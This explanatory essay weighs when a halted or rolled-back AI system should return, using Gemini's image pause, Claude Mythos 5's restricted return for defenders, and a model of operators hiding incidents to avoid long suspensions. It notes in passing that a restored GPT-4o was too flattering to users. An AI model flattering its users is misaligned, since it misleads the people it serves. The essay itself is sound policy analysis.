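On 22 February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Users had been getting historically inaccurate pictures, such as black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he expected the feature back within weeks. It began to return on 28 August with a new image model, at first only for paying subscribers using English. Google still excluded images of children and realistic images of identifiable people.

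Google did not say when it had a working repair, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the six months it needed. The fault was offensive, but users spotted it immediately and Google could switch the feature off again within hours. A small trial in the spring would have risked little. When failures are mild, obvious and easy to stop, the harm from delay usually outweighs the risk of an early return. Images of real people can do worse damage, as Grok's did, so Google was sensible to treat that risk separately by excluding them.

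After a rollback, developers should compare the patched system with the version that people are using in the meantime, which may also have faults. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025, for example, was also too flattering. Suppose an older version harms users in 4 of every 10,000 sessions, and its patched replacement has an 80 per cent chance of causing one such harm per 10,000 sessions and a 20 per cent chance of causing ten. The replacement would cause 2.8 harms per 10,000 sessions on average, so waiting is expected to do more harm, despite the 20 per cent chance that the patch made things worse. This argument assumes that both versions can do the same kind of harm, so it fails if the newer one could also do something far more serious, such as attack other people's computers.

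A halt can also take tools away from people who protect others. When the US government halted Claude Mythos 5, security teams lost a model that could find flaws in their own software, while attackers kept their other tools. The case for an early return is strong if attackers can get similar help elsewhere and the operator can verify who the defenders are. That case supports access only for those defenders and has little bearing on a public release. Mythos 5 returned with this kind of restricted access.

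Finally, Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. Suppose a company estimates that a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, and that discovery would bring the same halt as reporting it, plus a penalty worth 100 days' revenue. If the halt would last 20 days, reporting costs 20 days' revenue and hiding costs 24 on average, so reporting is slightly cheaper. If the halt would cost 1,000 days' revenue, hiding is far cheaper, at 220 on average.

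Eide and Holt offer no evidence of how often operators hide incidents to avoid a halt. Even a short halt can be enough of a motive, as when the owner of Davis-Besse misled the NRC in a dispute over a few months of operation. But a halt like the one at Three Mile Island Unit 1, which lasted more than six years, gives other operators a much stronger reason to keep quiet. Regulators can weaken that reason by publishing what a system must do to return and how long each review should take. They should not let a particular system return early to discourage concealment, because the risk that its operator will hide a future incident is not evidence that the original fault has been repaired.
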